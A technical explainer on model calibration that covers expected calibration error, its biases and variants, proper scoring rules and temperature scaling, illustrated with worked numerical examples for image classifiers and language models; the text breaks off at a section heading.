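# Temperature scaling and expected calibration error, from classifiers to language models

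## Confidence, calibration and how language models are trained

In machine learning, calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and the share of them that are correct. A weather service that forecasts an 80% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and temperature scaling is the usual way to reduce it with little compute. Both became standard for image and document classifiers after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used ECE to measure the overconfidence of neural networks and temperature scaling to correct it. Researchers have since applied both to language models, where they fit some tasks well and others badly.

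### Classifiers and their confidence

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, its label set. For a photograph the label set might be cat, dog and fox. The last layer of a neural classifier outputs one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns K logits into K probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

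Softmax turns logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model answers with the most probable class, cat, and its confidence is the probability of that class, 0.84. This calculation does not make the confidence trustworthy. Softmax outputs are positive and add up to one whatever the logits are, and doubling all three logits would raise the confidence to 0.98 without changing the answer.

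Calibration is the condition that gives the number a meaning:

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a model is calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 to be correct. This condition applies to a population of predictions, so a single wrong answer at 0.8 is no evidence against it. It also concerns only the top answer. A stricter version covers the probabilities of every class, so among all photographs that receive (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the three classes must occur in those proportions. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, warn that later authors do not always notice how much weaker the top-answer version is.

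Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value and nobody can check the condition point by point. The practical substitute is to group predictions into bins, say all those between 0.7 and 0.8, and to compare averages. A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, since accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. (ECE is the average vertical gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.)

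The method dates back to at least 1920. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from that year that groups 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a rate of 53%, so that bin's point sits above the diagonal and the forecasts look too low. With one fewer rainy day, the rate would have been 47%, inside the bin. A reliability diagram without counts doesn't show how easily a point could shift, because a point based on 15 cases looks the same as one based on 15,000.

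### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. Model A assigns every answer a confidence of 0.8. Model B assigns 0.99 to 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 0.90 to the other 50, of which 32 are right.

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in finding the 20 mistakes. Model B is overconfident in both groups, since its 0.99 answers are right 96% of the time and its 0.90 answers 64% of the time. Rechecking only the 0.90 group would still catch 18 of the 20 mistakes. Model B has better discrimination, meaning that its confidence more often ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

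The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Each model has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. For Model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for guessing. Model B ranks 864 pairs correctly and ties on 672, so its AUROC is (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 0.2 from all of Model B's confidences would leave its AUROC at 0.75.

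Whether AUROC or calibration matters more in deployment depends on the use, though Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider calibration more useful. A reviewer with time for 50 answers needs a good ranking and can ignore the confidence values, but those values must be calibrated if answers are accepted above a fixed threshold. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best rule is to act only when confidence is above 0.8, as Silva Filho and colleagues show. Applied to Model B, that rule would accept every answer, including the half that are right 64% of the time.

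### Scores that reward true probabilities

Two older scores are computed one prediction at a time, without bins. Negative log-likelihood (also called log-loss or cross-entropy) is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a squared error. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability of "yes" and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For several classes, it is the sum of these squares over all classes and ranges from 0 to 2, although many authors halve it.

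Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability and by nothing else. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, present the idea as a penalty that a forecaster tries to keep small. Take an event whose true probability is q and a forecaster who states p. The expected Brier penalty is

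q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't affect the last term. The first term is zero only at p = q, so moving the forecast away from q in either direction raises the expected penalty. The absolute distance |p − y| lacks this property, though it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p and lowest at p = 1 whenever q is above one half. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% minimizes the expected penalty by forecasting 100%.

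The table below scores the two models on whether each answer was right. The last row replaces Model B's 0.99 and 0.90 with the true rates, 0.96 and 0.64.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Model B | 80% | 0.75 | 0.169 | 0.545 |
| Model B, corrected | 80% | 0.75 | 0.134 | 0.411 |

Model B scores slightly worse than a model that always states 0.8. Correcting its confidence values makes it score clearly better, even though its answers and their ranking stay the same. Proper scores combine calibration and discrimination, but the two can be separated. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) writes the average score as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score for always stating the overall rate. For Model B's Brier score, that is 0.0343 − 0.0256 + 0.1600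 = 0.1687. The correction removes the first term and leaves the other two unchanged.

The split helps prevent two misreadings. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that high accuracy alone can produce a low score, even when calibration is poor. A poor model can also have a low calibration error. Resin re-examined a published recalibration method on seven image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method cut the average miscalibration term from 0.039 to 0.003 (on a scale multiplied by 100), but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled.

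### Why image classifiers became overconfident

Guo and colleagues opened their paper by comparing two classifiers on CIFAR-100, a five-layer LeNet (a 1998 design) and a 110-layer ResNet (then a recent one). The ResNet was much more accurate, with a test error of 27.8% against the LeNet's 44.9%. But its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while the LeNet's was close to its own. The ResNet's ECE was 16.5% and the LeNet's was 4.9%. The difference depends a good deal on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the ResNet's ECE was 4.6% and the LeNet's was 3.0%.

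Their explanation starts from the training loss, negative log-likelihood. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. Moving the true class from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.001 without changing the answer. But on a new image, a wrong answer given with 0.999 confidence produces a loss of at least 6.9. The network can therefore overfit the likelihood, so that its loss falls on training images and rises on new ones, even while its accuracy on new images keeps improving.

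Guo and colleagues showed this in one training run of a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth (which skips layers at random during training). After 250 epochs, or passes through the training images, they cut the learning rate tenfold, and both test error and test likelihood immediately improved. Over the rest of the run, the likelihood got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They also found more miscalibration in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal signals) or had less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim that any of these caused it.

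Later work supports the mechanism better than the trend. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) directly measured the disconnect that Guo and colleagues described. They split the validation loss of a smaller ResNet into one part for calibration and another for how well the network tells classes apart, then tracked both through training. The two parts reached their lowest points at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither.

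*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and did not find that more accurate networks are generally worse calibrated. Two newer designs without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within a family, larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images, but in most families they were better calibrated on corrupted or unusual images. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference, even over a 300-fold range. Minderer and colleagues inferred that architecture matters a lot, mostly by ruling out size and pretraining.

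Their findings did not hold for later models either. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested a newer generation of models on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class photograph benchmark, and found underconfidence. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). One known cause of underconfidence is label smoothing, which mixes a little uniform probability into the training targets. Minderer and colleagues had also seen underconfidence in the only model family they studied that used it. "Modern networks are overconfident" was a fair description in 2017 but is a poor guide to any particular model since, so the direction of a model's error has to be measured.

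### From next tokens to assistants

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. Its vocabulary is fixed before training and typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

Given some text, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into a probability distribution over the next token. In Barolo's illustration, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and small amounts to thousands of others. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. At each step, the model is therefore a classifier whose label set is its vocabulary. The 8% is the probability that a certain word comes next, and it takes extra work to get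 from such probabilities to the probability that a statement is true.

Pretraining produces a base model by fitting the model's weights to a vast body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t, which is the same as minimising negative log-likelihood. This loss is a strictly proper score, so its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution of next tokens in the training text. Image classifiers train on the same kind of loss and can still end up overconfident, so the loss alone does not guarantee good calibration. One difference is repetition. An image classifier may train on each image hundreds of times, while Berta and colleagues note that models pretrained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated.

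Instruction tuning continues training on a much smaller, curated set of instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still next-token likelihood, now computed on the response tokens, so it remains a proper scoring rule. However, the model's predictions are now scored against demonstrations of how an assistant should reply instead of text from the web at large.

Preference training changes the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the instruction-tuned model writes several responses, people rank or compare them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce responses with high reward, usually with a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the model to the comparisons without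 a separate reward model. Expected reward is linear in the probability of each response, like the plain-distance rule above, so alone it is highest when all the probability is on the best-rewarded response. The penalty for drifting keeps the model from that extreme. Instruction tuning and preference training are together called post-training, and most people who use a language model use one that has been through both.

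## Expected calibration error and what it leaves out

Expected calibration error reduces a reliability diagram to one number, the weighted average of its gaps. For n predictions in M bins, the formula is

ECE = (n_1/n) × |acc_1 − conf_1| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, acc_m is the share of them that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence.

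Suppose a model answers 60 questions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 right, then answers 40 more with a confidence of 0.60 and gets 24 right. The 0.95 answers are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. The 0.60 answers are right 60% of the time, so they have no gap. ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so confidence is off by nine percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so an underconfident model could also score 0.09. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, although a bin with only a few predictions can determine its value.

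Guo and colleagues credit ECE to *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), which presented a correction method for binary classifiers. The formula, with ten bins, had already appeared in a preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). The original measure compares the predicted probability of one fixed outcome, such as rain, with how often it occurs. Guo and colleagues instead compared confidence in the top answer with accuracy. This changes the binning even for yes-or-no questions. A 10% forecast of rain goes in a low bin under the original definition but a high bin under the later one, because it is also a 90% forecast of no rain.

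Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the name is slightly misleading. The true expected error is defined over all the predictions a model might make, and a test set only gives an estimate of it. They prefer "estimated calibration error", which has the same initials.

### Low scores for poor confidence

The model in the example got 72 of its 100 answers right. If we replace every confidence with 0.72, all the predictions fall into one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECE drops from 0.09 to zero. But a constant confidence doesn't help us find the mistakes, as with Model A earlier. A better correction would change 0.95 to 0.80 and leave 0.60 alone. ECE is also zero for this correction, but the Brier score is lower (0.192, compared with 0.202 for the constant). Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can push its ECE towards zero in this way, which Sanz-Guerrero and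 von der Wense list among the differences between the measures.

ECE can also be misleadingly zero when errors within a bin cancel. For example, a model might give 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, half about history and half about law, and get 47 of the history questions and 33 of the law questions right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, so ECE is zero. Yet the model is underconfident by 14 points on history and overconfident by 14 points on law, so a lawyer who relied on the 0.8 would overestimate its accuracy on law questions.

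Computing ECE for each subject would expose this, but only if someone had thought to separate history from law. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a way to search for such groups without naming them first. The method computes a residual for each prediction, which is 1 minus the confidence if the answer is correct and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. A small neural network then learns to arrange the inputs so that those with similar residuals lie close together. The average residual among an input's neighbours estimates how over- or underconfident the model is on inputs of that kind. The training loss penalizes neighbourhoods with too few members, because otherwise the network could isolate every input and treat each lucky or unlucky answer as its own region.

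They first tried this on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. They generated 10,000 points in three clusters and set the true log-odds of a positive outcome 1 below the model's in one cluster, equal to the model's in another and 1 above in the third. Where the model's confidence was 0.5, the true probabilities were about 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. The reliability diagram for the whole set looked almost perfect because the errors cancelled. Without access to the cluster labels, the method produced estimates that correlated at 0.95 with the true errors on test points.

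Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then examined twelve language models on four benchmarks. Many combinations of model and benchmark had both overconfident and underconfident regions, but in others the error was similar across regions. No one knows the true probabilities for real questions, so the evidence is less direct than in the artificial test. The main evidence is that correcting confidence region by region reduced the error in badly miscalibrated regions, where corrections based on the confidence value alone were less effective. This is plausible, because a correction based only on the confidence value has to change a 0.8 on a history question and a 0.8 on a law question by the same amount.

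When the groups are known in advance, a simpler remedy is to compute calibration error separately for each group. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, does this for each held-out part of the data and averages the results. The share of images with cancer differs between the parts, and pooling them would let overestimates in one offset underestimates in another.

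### Bin width and bin size

Errors can also cancel within a bin that is too wide. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.72 and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.78 and gets 70% right. A bin from 0.7 to 0.8 contains all 100, with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 75%, so the gap is zero. If we split the bin at 0.75, each half has a gap of 0.08. Merging two bins can lower ECE but never raise it. Using five bins therefore never gives a higher ECE than splitting each of them in two and scoring the same predictions.

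Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width. The main alternative, which *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) calls equal-mass binning, sets the boundaries so that every bin has the same number of predictions. The choice matters most when most confidences are near one end of the scale. If 900 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put all 900 into a single bin, where errors at 0.91 and at 0.999 can offset each other, and leave only 100 for the other nine. Ten equal-mass bins divide the 900 among nine bins, but put the remaining 100 into one bin that may stretch from 0.3 to 0.9. The oral cancer study chose equal-mass bins because they are never empty.

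The benchmark study also describes class-wise versions of ECE, which bin the probabilities of each class separately, compute an error for each class and average the errors. A classifier that gives foxes too much probability and dogs too little can have a low top-answer ECE but a high class-wise ECE.

Very narrow bins avoid the problem of wide bins, but they hold fewer predictions, so chance has a larger effect on the measured gap between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions in a bin, all at a confidence of 0.8, we expect eight to be right, but exactly eight are right only about 30% of the time. Seven or nine right would each count as a gap of 0.1, and since ECE uses absolute values, the shortfalls do not cancel the excesses. The average gap in such a bin is about 0.10, although the true gap is zero. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, it would be about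 0.01.

ECE is therefore biased upwards for a well-calibrated model, and the bias grows as the same data are divided into more bins. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers at confidences very close to 0.8 has an expected ECE of about 0.03 with one bin, but about 0.10 with ten equal-count bins, which is as high as the overconfident model's 0.09 in the first example. Splitting the test set by subject to look for hidden errors also increases the bias, because each subject has fewer predictions per bin.

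Meteorologists noticed this bias long ago and proposed subtracting an estimate of it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proved how much the subtraction helps for the squared version of the error, which averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones. If all B bins receive a reasonable share of the predictions, the number of test examples needed is proportional to B for the plain estimate and to √B for the corrected one. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore requires 100 times as many examples without the correction, but only 10 times as many with it.

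The correction is easy to compute. In the form that *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) gives, each bin's squared gap is reduced by the variance of the outcomes in the bin divided by n_m − 1. For answers that are either right or wrong, this is

(acc_m − conf_m)² − acc_m(1 − acc_m) / (n_m − 1)

If seven of ten answers with confidence 0.8 are right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.21/9 = 0.023, so the bin contributes −0.013. Some contributions have to be negative for those from a calibrated model to average zero. The correction does not work for the absolute gaps in ordinary ECE, so papers that report ECE usually leave the bias in. A difference in ECE of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models on a few hundred questions may be noise.

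### SmoothECE

Binning also means that a tiny change in confidence can change ECE a lot, and more data does not fix this. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with confidence 0.799 and gets 30 right, and answers another 50 with confidence 0.801 and gets them all right. If there is a bin boundary at 0.8, each bin has a gap of 0.199 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.199. If the 0.801 confidences drop to 0.799, all 100 answers fall into one bin with 80% accuracy, and ECE drops to 0.001.

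SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, avoids the jump by replacing bins with a moving average. At each confidence level, it averages the residuals of nearby predictions, with weights that shrink smoothly with distance. SmoothECE is the average size of these smoothed residuals, with more weight on levels that have more predictions. In the example, it would be close to zero both before and after the change, because 0.799 and 0.801 are practically the same level.

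The width of the moving average, or bandwidth, does the job of bin width. SmoothECE normally sets it automatically from the data. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, fixed it at 0.05 instead, so that their results would be closer to an ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide and easier to compare with earlier work. They accepted somewhat weaker guarantees in return. With a bandwidth of σ, the guarantee is

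distance − σ ≤ SmoothECE ≤ (1 + 1/σ) × distance

where "distance" is roughly the smallest average change in confidence that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. In the example with the boundary at 0.8 it is only 0.001. For σ = 0.05, a SmoothECE of 0.03 guarantees that the distance is at most 0.08. It also guarantees that the distance is at least 0.0014, which is too low to be of much use.

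SmoothECE solves only the problem of bin boundaries. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence still scores zero, and opposite errors on history and law still cancel if they occur at the same confidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's opening illustration shows a model with a low SmoothECE that is overconfident in one region and underconfident in another.

### Why results for language models are hard to compare

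For multiple-choice questions, a language model gives a probability to every option, and researchers disagree about which of these probabilities to score. Top-answer scoring follows Guo and colleagues and uses only the probability of the option the model ranks highest. All-options scoring is closer to the original binary measure. It treats every option as a separate yes-or-no prediction, so a four-option question contributes four probabilities, one for the correct option and three for wrong ones.

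The two methods can give very different results for identical outputs. Suppose a model gives its favourite option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each on every question, and that the favourite is right 70% of the time. The top-answer ECE is 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27. With all-options scoring, a quarter of the probabilities are at 0.97 and have the same gap of 0.27. The other three quarters are at 0.01. One of these three options is correct on the remaining 30% of questions, so each is correct 10% of the time on average, which is a gap of 0.09. The all-options ECE is

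0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.135

The all-options ECE here is exactly half the top-answer ECE. The probabilities for a question add up to one, so any excess on the favourite is matched by an equal shortfall across the other options. The total gap is therefore twice the gap on the favourite, but it is averaged over K options instead of one prediction. When the favourite and the other options fall into separate bins, as they do here, the all-options ECE is 2/K times the top-answer ECE. For questions with ten options, it would be a fifth.

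Which method is better depends on what the probabilities are for. Top-answer scoring suits someone who will act on the model's answer, because it directly measures whether to trust that answer. A doctor who wants to know whether a 5% chance of a rare disease really means 5% also needs the probabilities of options other than the top answer to be right. Neither method checks the stricter version of calibration, which concerns all the probabilities for a question together.

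Papers on language models differ in which answer probabilities they include. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) include the probabilities of all options in their calibration charts but compute ECE from the top answers only, to match what they took to be the convention. An ECE worked out from one of the charts will therefore differ from the reported figure, which they note is larger than scoring all options would give. They also report a root-mean-square version of the error, which they consider better founded in theory but less common.

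OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains calibration plots for part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The plots include the model's probability for every option. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plots only the probability of the selected answer, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Although the two sets of plots look alike, a point at a low probability in the medical plots represents answers that the model chose with little confidence, while in OpenAI's it mostly represents options that the model rejected.

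Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also used MMLU and describe their method as all-options scoring with ten equal-width bins. Nakkiran and colleagues studied free-form answers, which have no options to score. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. If the true share is 0.70, an estimate from 50 answers has a standard error of about 0.065, which is larger than their smoothing bandwidth.

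| | Predictions scored | Source of confidence | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, charts | all options | probability of each option | 10 equal-count bins |
| Kadavath and colleagues, ECE | top answer | probability of the top option | 10 equal-count bins |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | all options | probability of each option | bins by confidence |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | all options, as stated | probability of each option | 10 equal-width bins |
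| Nakkiran and colleagues | largest group of answers | share of 50 samples | SmoothECE, bandwidth 0.05 |

Even when two papers make the same choices, accuracy limits ECE. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the top-answer ECE of a model that is overconfident throughout cannot exceed one minus its accuracy. This limit is 0.10 at 90% accuracy and 0.50 at 50%. Nakkiran and colleagues draw it as a line in their plots of calibration error against accuracy. Without that line, a more accurate model may look better calibrated only because it has less room for overconfidence.

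The ceiling can also be used to check a published result. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU results, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, has an accuracy of 58.14% and an ECE of 0.4214 when prompted in its chat format. With four options, the all-options ceiling for an overconfident model is half the top-answer ceiling, or (1 − 0.5814)/2 = 0.21. The reported ECE is twice that. The other five models in the same setting also exceed their all-options ceilings, two of them only slightly.

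A model could in principle break the ceiling by being much more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. The Brier score in the same row, 0.4161, rules this out as an explanation for Gemma. Averaged over all four options, the Brier score could not be higher than about 0.32 at that accuracy, whatever the probabilities were. Top-answer scoring fits far better. A model that was completely certain of every answer would have a top-answer ECE and Brier score of 0.4186 each, very close to both reported values. (The ECE is 0.003 above this figure, an excess that a few underconfident bins could produce.)

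The table most likely contains top-answer scores, despite the description of the method. Comparisons between the models in the table would still be valid if every row was calculated the same way. But comparisons with other work should use top-answer results, such as the ECE values of Kadavath and colleagues, not OpenAI's all-options plots.

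## Temperature scaling and what one parameter can correct

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence by dividing every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

At T = 1, these are the model's original probabilities. A higher T shrinks the differences between logits and spreads the probability more evenly, while a lower T concentrates it on the top answer. For a question with four options and logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

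| T | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 2.5 | 0.610 | 0.184 | 0.123 | 0.083 |

Raising T from 1 to 2.5 cuts the model's confidence from 0.93 to 0.61, but its answer is still A. The answer stays the same for any logits and any positive T, because the ratio between the probabilities of two options a and b is exp((z_a − z_b)/T), which is above one whenever z_a is larger than z_b. Every option therefore keeps its rank, and accuracy cannot change. Guo and colleagues report error rates for 19 combinations of dataset and network, and temperature scaling changed none of them.

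Temperature scaling can be applied without access to the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one has the same effect as dividing the logits by T.

### Fitting the temperature

We choose T using labelled examples that the model did not train on. We keep the model's weights fixed and search for the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on these examples. Suppose a two-class model gives logits of 3 and 0 for each of 100 held-out photographs, so its confidence is always 0.95, and it gets 80 right. Its average loss, the negative log-likelihood per photograph, is 0.649. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.500 when the confidence is 0.80, which requires 3/T = log 4, or T = 2.16.

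Real logits vary from one input to the next, so a single T can rarely match confidence to accuracy everywhere. But at the best T, the average logit of the true class equals the average we would expect if the model's probabilities were correct. In the example, the true class has an average logit of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and a confidence of 0.80 gives the same expected value.

This equation, which matches the model's probabilities to the labels on one average, links temperature scaling to the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy, the sum of −p log p over the classes, measures how spread out a distribution is. Guo and colleagues proved that temperature scaling gives the highest total entropy of any assignment of probabilities to the held-out examples that satisfies the equation. Maximizing entropy under one such constraint produces probabilities proportional to exp(λz) for some number λ, and T is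 1/λ.

Mattei and Loureiro proved that the loss is convex in 1/T, so a search for the best T can't get stuck in a local minimum. There is a single best T if the model makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples and its logits are better than chance. If it makes no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and every confidence approaches 1. A model that gets all 50 questions in a small calibration set right would therefore end up with a confidence of 1 on every answer. To prevent this, they suggest not allowing T below 1, or smoothing the labels slightly. The same result explains why the training data are no use for fitting T, since a large network gets nearly all of them right.

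Another way to choose T is to make average confidence equal accuracy on the held-out examples. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) proposed this rule in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* and compared it with the likelihood fit on eight pairings of image classifier and dataset. The likelihood fit gave temperatures from 1.07 to 2.14, so all eight models had been overconfident. The two rules differed by at most 0.14 in temperature and half a percentage point in ECE. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter little for such models, although the new rule did clearly better on artificial problems that Clarté and colleagues constructed.

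Temperature scaling is much older than its use on neural networks. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. If forecasts are calibrated, the fitted value should be close to 1. Medical researchers still use versions of this test. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration when they applied it to neural networks.

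### What a change of temperature does to uncertainty

Raising T always increases the entropy of the probabilities for a given input, unless they are already equal. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof, in which the entropy's rate of change depends on the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. They also point to a stronger property, known since the 1960s, which implies that the combined probability of the top two or top three classes never rises with T. In the four-option example, the combined probability of A and B falls from 0.98 at T = 1 to 0.79 at T = 2.5.

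Temperature scaling also makes the smallest change that reaches a given entropy, if we measure change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For example, if the original probabilities are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, the closest distribution with an entropy of 0.9 is roughly 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62, which temperature scaling produces at a temperature of about 2.7.

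These guarantees hold for each input, but not necessarily for averages over many inputs. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 on half of its photographs and 0.2 on the other half, with "dog" as the only alternative. It predicts that 60% of the photographs show cats. At T = 2, the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.33, and the predicted share of cats rises to 65%, further from an even split. Scaling can change a classifier's estimate of how common a disease is in the same way, so it is useful to check this average afterwards.

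### Rival methods

Platt scaling, published in 1999, is the older method for two classes. It replaces the logit z with az + b and fits a and b by minimizing negative log-likelihood. The multiplier a corresponds to 1/T, and the offset b shifts every prediction towards one class, which helps if, for example, a model forecasts rain too often. Guo and colleagues extended Platt scaling to more classes in two ways. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus an offset. Temperature scaling is the special case of both with one multiplier for all classes and no offsets.

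Histogram binning groups held-out predictions by their probability and replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, so if predictions between 0.9 and 1.0 are right 82% of the time, they all become 0.82. Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it chooses the boundaries from the data and only requires that the steps never go down. Both methods were designed for yes-or-no predictions. With K classes, Guo and colleagues ran them once per class and rescaled the results to add up to one. Correcting each class separately can change the model's answer. If the correction for cats lowers 0.50 to 0.45 and the one for dogs raises 0.40 to 0.48, the answer switches from cat to dog.

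Guo and colleagues tested these methods on image and document classifiers. The table gives some of their results as ECE in percent, computed with 15 bins. The deep averaging network (DAN) and the TreeLSTM classify text.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
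| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | failed | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| 20 News (topics), DAN | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 | 5.52 |
| Reuters (topics), DAN | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 |
| Film reviews, 5 ratings, TreeLSTM | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.09 | 1.65 |

Temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, while matrix scaling raised it to 25.49%. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image experiments and was close to the lowest in the others, so Guo and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that it beat every other method on images. It was not the best method in any of the four text experiments, and it made ECE slightly worse on Reuters, where the model was already well calibrated.

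ECE alone overstates how well histogram binning performed. On ImageNet, histogram binning reduced ECE a little but raised the ResNet's error rate from 22.3% to 48.1%. On CIFAR-100, the error rate rose from 27.8% to 34.8%. Isotonic regression raised the error rate by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

### Why fewer parameters won

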